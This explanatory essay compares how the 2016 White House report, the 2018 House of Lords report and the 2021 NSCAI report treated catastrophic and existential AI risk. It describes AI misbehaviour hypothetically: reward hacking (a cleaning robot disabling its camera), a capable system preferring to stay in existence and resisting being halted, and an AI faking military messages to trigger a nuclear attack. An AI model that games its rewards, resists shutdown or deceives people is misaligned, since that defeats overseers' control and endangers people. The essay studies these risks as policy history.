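# How government AI reports from 2016 to 2021 treated catastrophic risk, and what changed later

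## What were these reports, and how can they be compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, such as recognising speech or translating a text. In the second half of the 2010s, several governments and parliaments published broad reviews of how AI might affect jobs, public services, regulation and war. A few of those reviews also discussed the older question of whether AI might one day kill people on a very large scale or permanently escape human control. Officials who wrote about AI from 2023 onward discussed that question at much greater length.

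Three of the early reviews matter most. The White House issued the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) in the last months of Barack Obama's presidency. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, from the upper chamber of the British Parliament, published *AI in the UK* (2018) eighteen months later. The last of the three is *The Final Report* by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which the US Congress created in 2018. The commission's members approved it unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Here, "baseline reports" means these three and the other official AI reviews from 2016 to March 2021, and "later assessments" means the official reports on AI risk from 2023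 onward.

### Who asked for them, and who wrote them

The executive branch produced the 2016 report on its own initiative. The report came from the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, formed in May 2016 under the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The subcommittee was responsible for coordinating the agencies, advising on policy and monitoring the technology. Its co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from twenty departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's staff. The report was meant to survey the state of AI, its uses and the policy questions it raised, and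 to recommend action.

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords set up its committee and asked it to examine what progress in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. Lord Clement-Jones chaired the thirteen members, who included the Bishop of Oxford, the sociologist Lord Giddens and the film producer Lord Puttnam. The members were generalists, so they had a specialist adviser, Mateja Jamnik, and a data science company taught them to program a neural network. The questions they set themselves included what risks AI might bring and how the country could avoid them.

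Congress gave NSCAI a more specific task. Representative Elise Stefanik introduced the bill in March 2018, she recalled at a September 2020 hearing (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Section 1051 of the annual defence authorisation act then required the commissioners to consider how to "advance the development" of AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. Internal papers in NSCAI (2020) list ten topics under that mandate, ranging from competitiveness, research and the workforce to the risks of military AI, including the risk that it might escalate a conflict.

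Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Senior members of congressional committees chose most of the commissioners, according to NSCAI's list of nominations. The members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. Defense One (2021) asked whose values a report by such a group would represent. Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society organisations, and that he had abstained from work on some of the recommendations.

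### How they took evidence

Between 24 May and 7 July 2016, the White House held five public workshops with universities and other partners, which more than 2,000 people attended in person. The one in Pittsburgh, held with Carnegie Mellon University, covered "AI Technology, Safety, and Control". The White House also issued a public request for information, published the 161 responses in September, and released its report on 12 October.

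The British process was slower and is easier to trace. The Lords committee received 223 written submissions and heard 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017. Members visited the AI company DeepMind, had a private briefing from the National Cyber Security Centre, and met researchers in Cambridge from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, who study the opportunities and risks of AI over the coming decades. Because the committee published its evidence and cited it in footnotes, readers can often find out who made a claim.

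That is much harder with NSCAI. The *Preface* to its final report names transparency as one of the commission's two guiding principles and lists five public plenary sessions, about fifteen hours of deliberation, more than 700 pages of draft material open for comment, and "hundreds of discussions" with outsiders. Some of this openness followed a lawsuit that the preface doesn't mention. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the commission, and a judge ordered it to announce its meetings, open them to the public and make its records available, Defense One reported.

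### What standing each report had

The three bodies had different kinds of authority, which affects how much readers can infer from a sentence in each report. In 2016 the executive branch was writing about its own plans. The National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology reviewed the text and concurred with it, and the president's science adviser, John Holdren, signed the covering letter with the chief technology officer, Megan Smith. Many of the federal agencies that received the council's recommendations had sat on the subcommittee that drafted them. A document drafted so closely with the agencies it addresses can hardly contradict current policy, and the next president may ignore it.

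A select committee of the House of Lords examines the government from outside. Its members come from several parties, and some belong to none. They address their recommendations to ministers, who reply in writing but need not agree. The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence was temporary and ceased to exist when it published its report, so it could not return to the subject or press for answers.

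NSCAI is harder to classify. The statute put it "in the executive branch" but let members of Congress appoint twelve of its fifteen commissioners. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, President Trump (2018) objected that this arrangement violated the separation of powers and said his administration would treat the commission as an independent entity. The commission could not give orders, but it could draft laws, and Congress was willing to use its drafts. Months before the final report existed, the subcommittee's chairman said at the House Armed Services Committee hearing that eleven provisions in that year's House defence bill were based on the commission's recommendations.

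The executive branch wrote the 2016 American report, while an independent commission wrote the 2021 one. A difference between them is therefore weak evidence that the US government had changed its position.

### The terms

Seven terms recur in the debate over these reports.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | A system for one kind of task | A program that labels photographs and can do nothing else |
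| General AI (AGI) | A system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks | One system that could keep a firm's accounts, argue a legal case and learn physics as well as a capable person |
| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every cognitive task | A system that outperforms all the world's scientists together |
| Misuse | People deliberately using AI to do harm | A criminal automates fraudulent emails and tailors each one to its victim, a case the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence mentioned |
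| Loss of control | AI systems acting outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | A program copies itself to other computers and keeps running after its operators try to stop it |
| Catastrophic risk | The chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths, short of human extinction | A terrorist group uses AI to help design a virus that kills millions |
| Existential risk | The chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future | Machines take over the decisions on which the future depends, and people can never take them back |

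Misuse and loss of control are ways harm might happen, while "catastrophic" and "existential" describe how large the harm is. A long chapter on misuse may contain nothing about catastrophe, because most fraud and hacking do far less harm than a catastrophe would.

Official reports did not always use the words this way. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) said that the outcomes of AI range from benign to "existentially threatening", then immediately discussed facial recognition and deepfakes (computer-generated fake video or audio). Both can seriously damage a free society, but neither is a plausible route to human extinction. Counting keywords would therefore mislead, so the reports should be compared by the harms they describe.

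The terms "narrow" and "general" also leave out systems that fall between them. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council said that each narrow application seemed to need its own methods, so none could be extended into a general intelligence. But a single large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text, can translate, write software and answer medical questions, whether or not it matches a person at everything. Such models are now called general-purpose AI, and the most capable are called frontier models. NSCAI called AI a "general purpose technology" in 2019, but it was referring to the whole field and the breadth of its uses.

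### Five questions for every report

The reports differ in length, purpose and audience, so a fair comparison needs to ask the same things of each.

1. Does it name the risk? A passage on bias, unemployment or road accidents does not count, however serious the matter. The text has to mention harm on a catastrophic or existential scale, or AI that nobody can control.
2. Does it give a likelihood or a date? The year in which general AI might arrive is one thing and the chance that it does harm is another. Authors can commit themselves on the first and say nothing about the second.
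3. Does it describe how the harm would come about? "AI could be dangerous" is no description. An account of who does what, which safeguard fails and why people cannot repair the damage gives a critic something to check.
4. Does any recommendation depend on it? The way to find out is to strike the risk from the text and see whether the recommendation still has a reason behind it. Better testing of self-driving cars would survive the cut. An emergency plan for an AI system that has escaped its operators would not.
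5. On whose evidence does it rely? Testimony from a company, a survey of researchers, a philosopher's argument and an experiment on a working system deserve different degrees of trust.

The fourth of these is probably the most revealing. Mentioning a danger is easy, but recommending a response is harder because somebody would have to spend money or give something up to carry it out.

### Silence and mandate

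If a report doesn't mention human extinction, its authors may have found the idea absurd, or they may have thought it serious but someone else's responsibility. A mandate, the formal statement of what a body is to examine, can also leave the subject out, in which case the omission reflects the wishes of whoever wrote the mandate.

Congress, for example, asked NSCAI how to advance AI, taking for granted that more and better AI was the aim. The explicit mention of risk in its list of topics concerned military use. NSCAI's early planning papers had a similar emphasis. They proposed five working groups, on leadership in research, leadership in security applications, benefits to citizens and the economy, preparing the public, and international competitiveness. One item for the group on the public was "How to accelerate acceptance and excitement". A study of how humans might lose control of machines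 would not have fit easily among these topics.

The commission's mandate still left room to discuss catastrophic risk. Its ninth topic was the evolution of AI and the means of managing it, and its tenth was anything else relevant to the common defence. The legal definition of AI covered systems "designed to think or act like a human". One commissioner, Jason Matheny, knew the arguments about catastrophic risk. He had worked on existential risks at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and co-chaired the task force behind the research plan that accompanied the 2016 White House report. In their 2019 interim report, the commissioners said they preferred to deal responsibly with narrow systems rather than focus on AGI in the near term. This is stronger evidence about their views than silence would be, but it is far from a denial that the danger exists.

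The Lords committee had a remit that could cover almost anything, and it chose to narrow it. Early in its report, it said that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI unless stated otherwise, because progress had come from narrow systems and these would probably affect people most. The committee was therefore responsible for what it left out, and readers can judge the reason it gave. The White House subcommittee was also free to cover a wide range of topics, since its duties included watching for important milestones in AI development.

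### Why the comparison runs to early 2021

Stopping at the end of 2019 would split NSCAI's work, although it would be a neater cut-off because it falls just before GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020. The commission first met on 11 March 2019, and its final report was originally due in October 2020. By November 2019 it had set AGI aside and settled on its main lines of effort. A December 2019 cut-off would include the NSCAI interim report, in which the commission warned that it was not yet in a position to make final recommendations, but exclude the final report, which contains them.

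The commissioners had seen the new models by the time they finished, which weakens the argument. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, they cited the GPT-3 paper and observed that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems able to write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose". They made the remark in passing, to show how hard AI is to forecast. They then imagined further progress of this kind being used for live translation of obscure languages. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made language models a pressing matter for governments, in November 2022, twenty months after the commission reported.

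## What did the 2016 White House report say about superintelligent AI?

In its 2016 report, the National Science and Technology Council named human extinction as a possible result of superintelligent AI, but advised that this prospect should have little effect on government policy. The discussion takes up five paragraphs on pages 7 and 8, in an introductory survey of the technology. Superintelligence and general AI do not appear in the executive summary or in any of the 23 recommendations.

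### The passage on general AI

The council saw remarkable progress by narrow AI in games, translation, image recognition and self-driving vehicles. It called general AI a "notional" future system and said a "broad chasm" seemed to separate it from narrow AI. Researchers had tried for decades to extend narrow systems into general AI, with little success. The council agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. In a footnote, it warned against seeing a machine do one thing well and imagining one that does everything. It noted that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but that it took forty.

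The report then described an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that is good at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still, until machines are far more intelligent than people. The council doubted that this was likely, or even possible. In a footnote, it said another plausible course was that machine intelligence would keep growing gradually after passing the human level. This objection concerns the speed of the process, since machines would still end up more intelligent than people.

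The council then described how people might be unable to understand or control superintelligent machines. If computers also ran many critical systems, it said, humans would at best no longer control their destiny and at worst be "extinct". Both outcomes count as existential risks.

The council added that the scenario had long been a subject of science fiction, and that "some influential industry leaders", whom it did not name, had recently drawn attention to such fears. It contrasted this vision with the hopes of "many researchers", who expected AI systems to become safe and ethical assistants, trainers and teammates.

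### The argument for leaving policy alone

The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified.

An official could accept this argument and still think the danger was real. It rests only on the idea that the best way to prepare for a distant problem is to work on smaller existing ones, such as the council's examples of security, privacy and safety. Agencies that learn to secure and test simple systems should be better prepared for powerful ones. The long timescale presumably mattered too, since agencies would need years to gain that experience.

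The council claimed that nearly the same policies would be appropriate whether or not the fears were justified, but it did not list the policies for either case. It did allow for some difference. It favoured research into longer-term capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring, and it wanted people who work with AI to consider long-term social and ethical questions. It also conceded that it was prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but said this should not be "the main driver" of AI policy.

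In the recommendations, "some attention" mostly meant monitoring. Recommendations 10 to 12 call for the subcommittee, the wider government and industry to track progress towards milestones, including any that might indicate that general AI is approaching. None of the three includes steps for officials to take if a milestone is reached.

### What the council took up under safety and control

The council gave more space to how existing or near-future systems might go wrong. Experts at its workshops had said that worries about safety and control were among the main obstacles to using AI in the real world. The council said that the people building a system should not deploy it unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable, but none of its recommendations made this binding.

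The council said the difficulty is that engineers build and test a system in the "closed world" of a laboratory and then release it into an "open world" full of things they did not foresee. It took its examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors. Amodei had spoken at the Pittsburgh workshop and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper uses an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five problems, and the council quoted the full list.

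- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera or covers the mess up. The robot earns its reward without doing the job.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Its owners cannot check every object, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional checks.
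- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned on a factory floor may be dangerous in an office.

None of these five problems requires a superintelligent machine, so the council could easily use the paper. The council treated them as practical obstacles to building a good robot and summed them up as the problem of giving machines common sense. It added that researchers were making slow progress.

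Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University and later a member of NSCAI, proposed one remedy. He argued that because it is hard to see how these algorithms reach their answers, developers should list the bad outcomes they can think of and write special tests for each. This method can only catch outcomes that someone has anticipated. The council gave the example of a photo-captioning program that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla" despite scoring well on photographs in general, an error that such testing might have caught.

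The council's other remedy was to make AI more like older branches of engineering. It said most of these began as a craft, became a commercial trade with accepted rules of thumb, and matured into professions with established theory and trained practitioners. AI was still partly an art, and its developers knew much less about proving that a design was safe than builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants did. In Recommendation 19, the council therefore asked AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies to continue working towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The recommendationَ includes no task for a federal agency, no funding and no deadline.

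### What safety researchers had asked for

People worried about advanced AI had a chance to influence the report. In the summer of 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited comments on topics that included safety and control. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) limited each response to 2,000 words and set a deadline of 22 July, less than four weeks after the notice appeared. The 161 responses came from individuals, academics, nonprofits and companies, according to Felten and Lyons (2016), the two officials who announced their release. The responses, collected in OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), range from one man's question about whether officials have seen *Terminator* to detailed research programmes.

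One of those programmes came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI safe. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that researchers feared a machine might pursue its programmed goal too well when the goal was slightly wrong, not that machines would become conscious and rebel, as they do in films. Soares compared this to writing a tax code, where people follow the incentives and the results surprise the legislators. A machine could produce such surprises much faster, and it would have no goodwill or common sense to soften them.

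Soares quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why a small mistake in a machine's goal could do great damage. If *n* quantities describe a situation and the machine's objective depends on only *k* of them, the machine has no reason to protect the other *n* − *k*, and it will often push them to extreme values if that helps it achieve the objective. For instance, a system that maximises a factory's output has no reason to keep the river clean unless its objective includes the river. Russell added that a sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

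In its passage on superintelligence, the council wrote of machines that people could not control, but did not explain why those machines would do anything harmful. It described reward hacking, a simple case of a badly specified goal, 25 pages later in the cleaning robot example, but did not connect it to superintelligence.

The report also associated the long-term concern about AI with novelists and industry leaders, and left out the AI researchers who shared it. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wrote *Superintelligence*, told OSTP that prominent researchers were concerned. He listed Russell, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and several professors.

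The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the largest society of AI researchers, told OSTP that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, although it cited no survey. In MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, a selection of the responses, the US Chamber of Commerce dismisses fears of rogue AI as a misunderstanding, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, says doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction. DeepMind's submission did not mention superintelligence, although its founders were on Bostrom's list. The council had to choose between experts who disagreed, but its report gives little sign of the disagreement.

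The table compares the main requests with what the council published.

| Request | Who made it | What the council published |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute | The full list of five problems |
| Public money for safety research | Future of Humanity Institute, Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, AAAI | Support in principle for research on longer-term challenges, but no sum |
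| A discipline of AI safety engineering, with funding | AAAI | Recommendation 19, without funding |
| Ways to halt a system that has an incentive to resist | MIRI, Future of Humanity Institute | Nothing |
| Incentives for developers to cooperate instead of racing | MIRI, Future of Life Institute | Nothing about racing, only a remark that competition might make laboratories more secretive |
| International limits on autonomous weapons | DeepMind, Future of Life Institute, Human Rights Watch | Recommendation 23, for a single US policy consistent with humanitarian law |

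The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made the most specific funding request, asking that at least 5% of AI funding go to safety and related work. The council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015, so the government's share would have been roughly $55 million a year. In Recommendation 13, the council asked for more long-term research, arguing that private firms invest too little in basic science, but it left long-term safety research to the companion research plan.

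Even where the text matches requests made in the submissions, the submissions may not have been the cause. The National Science and Technology Council said that several workshop speakers had mentioned *Concrete Problems*, and it described safety engineering as a common theme of the Pittsburgh workshop. Officials could have taken both ideas from the workshops.

The safety researchers and the government agreed about regulation. Bostrom called regulating AI because of long-term concerns "extremely premature and undesirable", and Soares also advised against broad intervention. The council reported a general consensus among respondents against broad regulation, though it gave no count. One dissenter, Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan, imagined a company's AI system that calculates that war is profitable, fakes messages to military personnel and launches a nuclear attack. He proposed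 licences, training and government oversight for the riskiest systems, and wanted some of them to log every decision. Most of the organisations that studied long-term risk wanted research and did not ask for strict rules on AI in 2016, so the council was not rejecting a request from them.

### How readers received it

MIRI called the outcome "very promising", highlighted the sentence about research on longer-term capabilities, and found the policy recommendations on general AI reasonable. Soares had asked mainly for research, and the council endorsed the idea but attached no budget.

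Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the report approvingly in the journal *AI & Society*. His *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* said that the council "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion, and welcomed "a note of sanity" in an overexcited debate. Bundy saw no sign that the disappointing progress towards general AI would improve, and called narrow systems "idiot savants". He criticised the council for not saying how to get usable explanations out of machine learning, for saying little about companies' collection of personal data, and for leaving the hard questions about jobs and autonomous weapons for later.

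The council noted that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison objected that the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He argued that because human minds have a physical basis, technology will eventually produce better ones. He predicted that wealthy people will buy the largest artificial brains and use them to become wealthier, until ordinary humans can no longer follow the most important policy discussions.

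Hibbard thought this mistake had led to weak recommendations. The council asked for transparency when state and local governments use federal money to buy AI for decisions about individuals, whereas Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to search for hidden systems much as it searches for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He suspected that officials had understated AI's impact to avoid alarming people, but he offered no evidence.

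President Obama gave his own view in an interview with *Wired*, which went online on 12 October, the date of the council's report, according to MIT News. In remarks quoted in Chorus.fm's *Barack Obama on AI, Medical Research, Self Driving Cars and the Future*, he distinguished specialised AI, already part of daily life, from the general AI of science fiction, in which computers decide that people are not very useful. MIRI reported that he had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security. He still thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. If general AI took three or five decades to arrive, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do.

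Obama's approach was close to the one in Recommendations 10 to 12. It works only if people can see the warning signs early enough to act. The council had recognised part of this problem when it wrote that secrecy among commercial laboratories could make progress harder to monitor.

### Answers to the five questions

1. The council named the risk. It mentioned both extinction and humans losing control of their destiny. It also discussed cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, but not as possible causes of a catastrophe.
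2. It gave a rough date for general AI, at least decades away, and no probability that general AI would do harm.
3. It described the harm only in outline: machines design better machines, people cease to understand them, and computers control critical systems. It did not say why the machines would act against human interests or which safeguards would fail.
4. Hardly any recommendation depended on the risk. Recommendation 19 would survive without it, because self-driving cars and drones need safety engineering anyway. The recommendations on monitoring would lose one of their reasons, but the government would still want to know how AI was progressing at home and abroad.
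5. The evidence was uneven. On timing, the council relied on a consensus of unnamed private-sector experts, and later in the report it cited a survey that Bostrom had co-written. It cited no source for its account of how superintelligence might end in extinction. For the practical safety problems it had a technical paper and the testimony of workshop speakers.

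## What did British and European parliamentary and expert reports conclude from 2016 to 2019?

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reached much the same conclusion as the White House had in 2016, but gave the danger less attention. The White House's National Science and Technology Council had described how superintelligent machines might cause human extinction, then advised officials not to let the prospect change their plans. The Lords committee wrote in its report's summary that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". It said it had discussed superintelligent machines and a world without work, but believed the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

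### Why the committee wrote about narrow AI

The committee defined general AI as a machine that has, or can at least convincingly simulate, all the intellectual capacities of a human being (paragraph 14). It limited its report to narrow systems and added that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI (paragraph 16). A footnote cites one source for this claim, a written submission by Michael Wooldridge, head of the computer science department at Oxford.

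Wooldridge gave oral evidence at the committee's first hearing, on 10 October 2017. According to the transcript in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, he called general AI a "nebulous" goal, the dream of self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one in the room. He said, "possibly provocatively", that there had been no substantial progress towards it, and that this was the kind of thing to discuss over a pint of beer. He said the real progress of the past decade had come on narrow tasks, where a program could learn from many examples of right and wrong answers. He thought conscious machines were not in sight, but he did not call them impossible.

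At the hearing, Wooldridge was talking about consciousness, but the committee's definition required only human-level abilities, real or simulated. A machine might match people at every intellectual task without being conscious, so a lack of progress towards consciousness would not show that such a machine was far off.

Lord Giddens, the sociologist on the committee, called Wooldridge's claim "rather central" and asked whether general AI was merely taking a long time or was logically impossible. He had in mind the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, in which a person answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Nick Bostrom, who was giving evidence beside Wooldridge, replied that the technology had changed. In older programs the letter A might stand for "apple", but the computer could not have recognised an apple. A newer system learns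 what apples look like from pictures, and a robot could connect that knowledge to handling real ones. Giddens was not persuaded, and a year later he told the House that there were good logical reasons why general AI would never happen.

The committee had historical grounds for caution. It recalled in its opening chapter that some researchers in the 1960s had expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation", and that two slumps in enthusiasm, known as AI winters, had followed. Britain's Alvey Programme of the 1980s had a budget of £350 million and failed in its main aim of making the country's computing firms more competitive. The committee also noted an argument by Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, that later writers had exaggerated how wild the early predictions were.

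Past disappointments are a reason to doubt confident forecasts, but they are weak evidence of how much harm general AI would do if it came. The committee's decision to write about narrow systems is weak evidence too, because it made the committee likely to find the kinds of risk that narrow systems pose. The committee therefore needed separate support for its conclusion that the real risks of AI are mundane, and it relied on Wooldridge's submission and on witnesses who thought the public was worrying about the wrong things.

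### Was superintelligence a distraction?

Many AI researchers and people connected with the industry told the committee that the public had an unduly negative view of AI, which they blamed on Hollywood and sensational reporting. Some added that talk of superintelligence drew attention to "threats which are still remote" and away from more immediate problems. For this second point, the committee cited two written submissions, one from John Naughton and one from Toby Walsh.

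The argument depends on attention being scarce, so that studying superintelligence takes time away from work on biased software or data theft. That may be true of newspapers, but it is less obviously true of a government, which can assign some officials to study the distant problem while others deal with the near one. Obama had proposed such a division in 2016.

Some of the witnesses also had an interest in the answer, because they feared that AI might meet the same hostility as genetically modified crops had in the 1990s and 2000s, which would make their own work harder. Others blamed the researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said that scientists exaggerated AI's potential in order to win grants, and the statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter asked why researchers were not working with journalists to get better stories published. The committee accepted part of this criticism and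 concluded that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI, but should explain the risks as well as build public confidence.

### What researchers of extreme risks told the committee

Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, was one of the first three witnesses. The chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, opened by asking about the biggest opportunities and risks "over the coming decade". Bostrom kept to that period, although the committee might have expected him to argue for taking extinction seriously. At least one member, Viscount Ridley, already knew his views, having flown to Mexico the previous year to debate with him. Bostrom mentioned better search engines and advertisements, self-driving cars, surveillance, facial recognition in China and autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Wendy Hall, the third witness and co-chair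 of a government review of AI, remarked that most of his examples were pretty negative.

Bostrom did not raise extinction or loss of control in the session. He said that current technology had very limited common sense and that nobody knew how much this would change in the next decade. He also warned against assuming that a robot able to do one task can do everything else a person with that skill could do, which is similar to the warning in the White House report.

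Bostrom's one comment on the distant future came in reply to the Bishop of Oxford, who had asked about ethics and regulation. Bostrom agreed with Wooldridge that Britain did not need a general AI law. He then said it might not be too early to set out a vision of AI for the common good, given the "more radical visions" of what would happen if the field really succeeded. He said the transition to machine intelligence should benefit all of humanity, not just one company or country. He was not proposing a law for the following year. When the chairman closed by asking each witness for the most important thing to do, Bostrom again called for moral leadership with a long-term view, alongside investment and better access to public data. The opening question asked only about a decade, which partly explains why he did not mention catastrophe, but he had other chances to raise it and made these milder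 requests instead.

The committee received a more direct treatment of catastrophic risk in written evidence from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, which published its submission on 20 October 2017. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) devoted the second of its three sections to the potential for future advances in AI to pose catastrophic risk. The third covered how governments might reduce such risks and how intervention could also make them worse. According to Beard, the centre's sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent its own submission.

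So the committee had heard from people who took the risk of catastrophe seriously. It also consulted them on smaller matters, citing Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute on fraudulent emails, for example. Its members visited the Leverhulme Centre in November 2017.

Members had visited DeepMind that September. Giddens later told the House that the company's goal was to "solve intelligence". The existence of a well-funded company with that goal was some evidence that general AI deserved attention, even if progress had been slight. Lord Hollick recalled DeepMind telling members during the visit that its owner, Google, had undertaken to leave the healthcare business within DeepMind and in London. Google absorbed that business in November 2018, and Hollick asked the government what it thought of the apparent breach.

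### Crime and cyberattacks

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence named three serious issues in its chapter on reducing the risks of AI: legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. Misuse worried witnesses because AI could remove the labour that limits some crimes. In spear phishing, for example, criminals send fraudulent emails tailored to each victim, which normally requires somebody to research every target. If a program does the research, the same criminal can attack far more people.

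The committee also described attacks on AI systems themselves. Researchers had found that changes to a picture or road sign too small for a person to notice could make an image-recognition program mistake it for a completely different object. One witness, the Reverend Dr Lyndon Drake, imagined someone showing a printed picture to a self-driving car to make it crash, or sending internet traffic that makes an automated weapon register a threat and kill an innocent person. The committee noted that slightly rotating or enlarging the image still defeated most such attacks, though recent experiments had produced more robust ones.

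It was unclear how much of this was already happening. In a poll at a 2017 security conference, 62% of attendees believed that hackers were already using machine learning. But Mark Briers of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that in his years in industry he had seen no evidence of AI in malicious software on company networks. He expected that to change within five to ten years. He thought states would build such weapons first, and that a much wider group would have them within about ten years. One reason, according to Chris Hankin of Imperial College London, was that anyone with basic programming skills could already use ready-made machine-learning functions without understanding them deeply.

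Viscount Ridley was sceptical, recalling "blood-curdling" presentations from ten or fifteen years earlier that had predicted viruses would soon make computing impossible. Briers agreed that the worst had not happened, but partly credited government pressure on companies to protect their systems. A forecast of disaster may look mistaken afterwards because people acted on it.

The committee made modest recommendations on misuse. It said that funders of AI research should require applicants to show that they understand how others might misuse their work. It also said that the Cabinet Office should consider AI in its cybersecurity strategy and commission more research on protecting datasets from sabotage. These recommendations address fraud, hacking and sabotage, which can do serious damage well short of catastrophe.

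### Autonomous weapons

The committee called the military use of AI perhaps the most "emotive and high-stakes" area of AI development. It admitted that it had lacked the time and capacity to deal with the subject properly, and said the subject merited a full inquiry.

At the hearing in October, Wooldridge had described how simple such a weapon could be. A cheap drone would carry explosives, a camera and a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card. The software would only have to recognise a human being, not identify a particular person, and the drone would then fly down and explode. He said a clever master's student could build it, and suggested international action like that against landmines. The committee heard few other accounts of AI killing people that were detailed enough for a critic to check.

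The committee's main recommendation was that Britain adopt the same definition of autonomous weapons as the rest of the world, or a similar one, because no other country shared Britain's. The definition matters because countries cannot agree to limit a weapon until they agree what it is. A government that defines "autonomous" very narrowly can also say that it has no such weapons while it builds drones that others would call autonomous.

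When the House of Lords (2018) debated the report on 19 November, Lord Browne of Ladyton spoke about autonomous weapons. An expert group under a 1980 treaty on cruel and indiscriminate weapons had met again that August, but had failed to define autonomous weapons and recommended meeting again the next year. Browne feared arms races and a lower threshold for using force. He also mentioned uncontrolled escalation in a crisis between major powers, which could lead to catastrophe if those powers have nuclear weapons. He had a connection with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and quoted one of its researchers, Shahar Avin, who wanted Britain to lead the negotiations.

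### A code and a summit

The committee proposed five principles for a shared ethical code and left enforcement to existing regulators, without recommending a new regulator or an AI-specific law. The Bishop of Oxford, a committee member, summarised the principles for the House: AI should serve the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should not erode data rights and privacy; everyone should have the education to flourish alongside it; and nobody should give machines the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people.

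The last of these is the closest the committee came to a rule about catastrophe. It covers autonomous weapons, and would cover a machine put in charge of a nuclear arsenal. But it only limits the power that people may give to machines. It includes no method for designers to prevent the danger MIRI had raised in 2016, that a system with a badly specified goal could gain power nobody gave it.

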